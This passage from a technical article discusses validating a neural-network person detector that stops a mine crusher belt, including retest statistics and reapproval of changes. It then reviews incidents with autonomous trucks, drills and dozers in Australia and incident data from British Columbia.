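A three-week delay is tolerable at the crusher. With two tests a year, the scanner fails for reasons other than dust on about 0.0039 of entries. If the camera's miss rate rises from 10% to 30%, this adds 0.0039 × 0.2 × 0.1 ≈ 0.00008 deaths a year, or about 0.000005 over three weeks, which is roughly half of what one eight-hour bypass adds.

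Even a camera within its limit will miss someone eventually, so a single miss doesn't prove that the camera has deteriorated. After falling back, the site should stage 29 entries in the condition where the miss occurred, which takes about a day. A camera that now misses 30% of people has about one chance in 31,000 of detecting all 29, while one that misses 1% has a 75% chance. If the camera misses anyone in the retest, the executive withdraws its approval.

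Weekly trials take longer to reveal a fault that appears only in some conditions. Suppose the camera starts to miss 40% of people in dust but still works in clear air. If the site tests in dust one week in five, it will see the first miss after 12.5 weeks on average (1 / (0.2 × 0.4)). Staging an entry in each of the five conditions every week would cut this to 2.5 weeks.

Performance can also decline without immediately ending a long run of successes. A camera whose miss rate rose to 30% four weeks ago has a 24% chance of having passed all four weekly trials since.

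### Why a new model needs new trials

Suppose the supplier offers version 4.3 of the network, which recognises dusty coats better than version 4.2. The formula for the size of the test is valid only if every trial has the same chance of a miss, which is no longer true if retraining has introduced new errors. If the site added nine successes with the new version to 20 with the old, the total would be 29, but the nine trials of the new version rule out only a miss rate above 28%.

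The site can still reuse the images from the old trials by replaying them through the new network. The replay counts as a new test of version 4.3 as long as the supplier hasn't used those images to train or choose that version. Choosing matters because a poor version could pass by chance. If the supplier tried ten candidates on the same 29 entries, and each missed 10% of people independently of the others, there would be a 38% chance that at least one detected everyone. The site also needs some live trials, because a replay doesn't measure response time or reflect changes in people and clothing since the recording.

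Another option is to run both versions on the same camera for a few weeks while only version 4.2 controls the belt. Each weekly entry then tests both, and whenever the versions disagree, the engineer can examine the image.

The old results carry over in full only if the network's behaviour hasn't changed. For example, the supplier may update the compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, without retraining the network. Van der Zwaan, of the compiler-testing company Solid Sands, warns that a compiler's optimisations can subtly alter numerical results. The site should therefore check that the outputs match on every archived image, and measure the response time again. Van der Zwaan also argues that the EU's Machinery Regulation ends the practice of qualifying software once and then freezing it. But Solid Sands sells continuous testing, and a mine can still keep a frozen network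 if it keeps checking its performance.

### Who reapproves each change

| Change | Old evidence that still applies | Who reapproves it |
|---|---|---|
| New network version | Tests of the scanner, contactors and brake | The manufacturer, with the notified body if its certificate covers only the old version, then the independent assessor and the executive |
| Lower threshold | All the detections, but not the false-stop count | The safety engineer and the executive |
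| Higher threshold | Only detections that would still clear the new threshold in time | The safety engineer and the executive, after new tests |
| New camera position | Tests of the contactors and brake, but little about recognition | The integrator, the assessor and the executive |
| New working practice | Equipment tests, if people still move and dress as they did in the tests | The executive, after a new hazard analysis with the crew |

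Lowering the threshold is the easiest change to justify, because any score that cleared the old threshold also clears the new one. For a higher threshold, the site can check the logged scores to see which detections it would have rejected. In the sample record from May 2027, the camera detected the person with a confidence of 0.62. A threshold of 0.65 would have rejected that image, and the stop would have come later or not at all.

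A camera can be moved by accident. If a passing loader knocks it 5 degrees sideways, its view shifts by about 1.7 metres at a distance of 20 metres, which is more than half the depth of the danger zone. Software can detect this by comparing the positions of fixed marks in the image with their approved positions.

Changes in working practice are the easiest to overlook, because nobody has to alter the equipment or ask for a new version. A production manager who orders wetter rock may not think of this as a change to the interlock. The site should therefore give managers outside the safety team a list of the assumptions in the safety case, and require them to consult the executive before changing anything on it.

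The new hazard analysis may need more than one method. *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, by Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues, reports trials of four methods in three one-day workshops, each with eight or nine people from the industry. Participants found a conventional hazard review easy to use and the most useful for identifying threats. For judging the effects and choosing follow-up actions, they preferred a method based on how people might actually respond to a situation. Hassall and colleagues conclude that no single method is enough. These results rest largely on participants' opinions of invented scenarios, so they don't establish which method would prevent the most accidents.

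### Incidents in Western Australia

Mines have used automated trucks, drills and dozers long enough for some such assumptions to have failed. Most of these machines follow assigned routes and rely on satellite positioning, radio links and obstacle sensors. Their record is weak evidence about how well a neural network recognises people, but better evidence about the roads, maps, messages and habits that any automatic system depends on.

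Haight and Burgess-Limerick (2023), in *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective*, found 61 incidents with automated equipment in the Western Australian regulator's database for January 2010 to May 2021. Of these, 53 involved haul trucks and eight drill rigs. The largest group was 18 incidents in which a crewed vehicle entered an autonomous truck's path, seven of which ended in a collision. Drivers were supposed to use a screen in the cab to see where the truck was going. One misread the truck's location on the screen, and another was looking at the screen instead of the road.

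A third driver failed to give way at an intersection and passed within 10 metres of a truck that had braked. The driver didn't report it, and the mine learned of it only from the truck's recordings. Haight and Burgess-Limerick suspect that the driver trusted the truck to stop. If so, confidence in a reliable interlock contributed to the kind of unsafe driving it was meant to protect against.

In 2018, someone entered the wrong boundary for an autonomous drill, and it crossed a line of cones into an area where people were working. Workers noticed and called the control room, and the autonomous drill stopped about 15 metres from a crewed one.

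Trucks lost traction on wet roads in another ten incidents. One was at BHP's Jimblebar mine on 16 March 2019, when an empty truck slid into the path of a loaded one during heavy rain. Mining Technology's *Two autonomous trucks collide in heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar hub* reports that the trucks were travelling at 14 and 27 km/h with no workers present. The trucks couldn't detect that the road was wet, so they depended on people to impose a lower speed. According to Fully Loaded, BHP confirmed that it had not done this because the storm was so sudden. A rain gauge that lowered the speed limit automatically would have removed the need for a person to act in time.

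While investigating, the regulator ordered BHP to improve its controls. At the time, the state's 2015 code of practice for autonomous mining had no specific advice on heavy rain, only a general statement about suspending work in bad weather. The state's chief inspector of mines later told Australia's Mining Monthly that the regulator was reviewing the code, partly to account for new technology.

The 2014 collision between an autonomous truck and a water cart also happened at Jimblebar, and a badly managed change contributed to it. The truck's turn was in the control system, but nobody had marked the intersection on the ground, according to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*. The regulator found that the mine's process for planning and assigning roads in the control system was inadequate. The truck detected the water cart but, at about 40 km/h, could not stop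 in time.

WorkSafe WA's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) describes a communication failure at a Western Australian mine in December 2019. A trailer that supplied wireless coverage to two autonomous trucks broke down, and the trucks stopped, as designed. The mine sent two operators to drive them away manually. Someone then deactivated the light vehicles in the control system, which removed the virtual safety zone around those vehicles. The trucks returned to autonomous mode and moved forward as the operators were boarding.

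The operators had treated a stopped truck as safe. The crusher's latched trip would have held until somebody reset it, but the truck's stop cleared automatically when the data changed. The regulator's list of causes also included staff's ability to override functions designed as critical safety controls.

### The Wilpinjong dozer, 2019

On 27 May 2019, a dozer working semi-autonomously reversed into a crewed excavator at the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales. The dozer pushed the 120-tonne excavator 1.5 metres sideways and hit it several more times while continuing towards its programmed position. It stopped about 14 seconds after the first contact, after its control system detected that its tracks were slipping. The excavator's operator was unhurt but needed help to get out. This account comes from the NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator*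 (2019).

Several assumptions failed together:

- **Detection.** The excavator did not have the dozers' positioning system, and a damaged sensor had disabled its other tracking system. Neither the dozers nor their remote operator could locate it.
- **Separation.** Part of the earth bank between the excavator and the dozers was missing, and inspections had not picked this up.
- **Communication.** After a meal break, the crew discussed the work but not where each dozer was. The excavator's operator believed that all three had moved south.
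- **Supervision.** The remote operator, a trainee working under instruction, was looking for a fault on another dozer.

The mine had started with one such dozer in 2015 and had four by 2018, but its risk assessment did not cover whether the extra machines needed extra controls. The mine had rejected collision avoidance for crewed equipment as not reasonably practicable, but fitted it to the excavator after the collision. A dozer now triggers an alert 25 metres from the excavator's centre and stops at 20 metres. Everyone who enters the area carries a device that can stop all the dozers within 400 metres, and crewed machines must stay at least two dozer lanes away from an active dozer.

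The mine also stopped requiring earth banks, because the electronic systems had become the main protection. That decision is questionable because the banks, although they had been unreliable, didn't depend on satellite positions or a working transmitter and could have served as a backup. The regulator gives no failure rate for the new system that would show the banks were unnecessary.

In May 2025, the same regulator published *Principal hazard*, a fact sheet that gives mines guidance on collisions involving equipment operating autonomously. It names five critical controls that inspectors will assess: mine layout, separation, proximity detection and collision avoidance, suitable autonomous systems, and isolation of energy sources. At Wilpinjong, separation had failed and the excavator had no working collision avoidance.

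### Recent figures and missing data

British Columbia publishes short weekly lists of mine incidents, which are among the few public figures for 2025 and 2026. The Government of British Columbia's *Weekly Summary of Reportable Incidents* (2026) labels six of the 24 incidents from 23 February to 1 March 2026 as "autonomous". Five involved trucks that slid, and one involved an unauthorised vehicle in an autonomous zone. From 22 to 28 June, three of 14 incidents had the same label. Two trucks slid and spun, one of them beside a grader, and a third stopped about 3 metres from a light vehicle that had entered its path.

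Road conditions and human behaviour are therefore still causing problems years after the Australian cases. In December 2025, a worker in the province boarded an autonomous truck without the required protection. The two operators in Western Australia came close to injury in the same way.

These lists can't show whether autonomous trucks slide more often than others. Two ordinary haul trucks also slid or lost control in that February week, and the province doesn't publish the hours either kind worked. Counting incidents by label also misses some cases. An autonomous truck that spun out and slid backwards a week earlier was listed under mobile equipment in general, as was one that slid out of its lane in snow in November 2025. New South Wales data has similar problems, because the state counts incidents by the date a mine reported them and sometimes reclassifies old ones, according to NSW Resources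 Regulator's *Quarterly safety report* (2026).

Results conflict even where researchers have operating hours. Haight and Burgess-Limerick report that haul-truck incidents at Jimblebar fell from 590 to 51 per million hours between the 2014 and 2018 financial years, as BHP introduced driverless trucks. That is a fall of more than 90%. Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022), in *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection*, cover the same years at what appears to be the same mine, but give averages of 968 incidents per million hours for trucks with drivers and 866 for driverless ones, a difference of about 11%. Both averages are above the first and last figures in the other series, so the two analyses probably counted incidents or hours differently.

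Rio Tinto's own figures show a clearer advantage for automation, with 0.27 near-collisions per million truck hours at autonomous sites and 2.76 at other sites. However, most of its autonomous sites are in Australia, and Haight and Burgess-Limerick note that the two groups of sites may differ in other ways.

Public databases also contain only what mines must report and choose to disclose. Pascoe and colleagues studied 998 incidents at a single mine, including those involving ordinary trucks, while the regulator's database had 53 autonomous-truck incidents for the whole state over eleven years. Companies and workers may disagree about when an incident happened. In 2025, a union at BHP's Escondida copper mine in Chile said that an autonomous truck had hit a shovel and another had overturned about a week earlier. BHP replied that one of the incidents had happened in March, according to *Escondida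 mine union warns of self-driving truck accidents* by Cambero, Siniawski and colleagues.

Much of the newer equipment works where public incident data are scarcest. In 2022 there were about 1,070 autonomous haul trucks worldwide, 706 of them in Australia. *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the Chinese supplier CiDi alone had more than 1,700 autonomous vehicles at about 30 quarries and coal mines, mostly in China. Haight and Burgess-Limerick searched internationally for detailed incident reports in 2023 and found them only in Australia.
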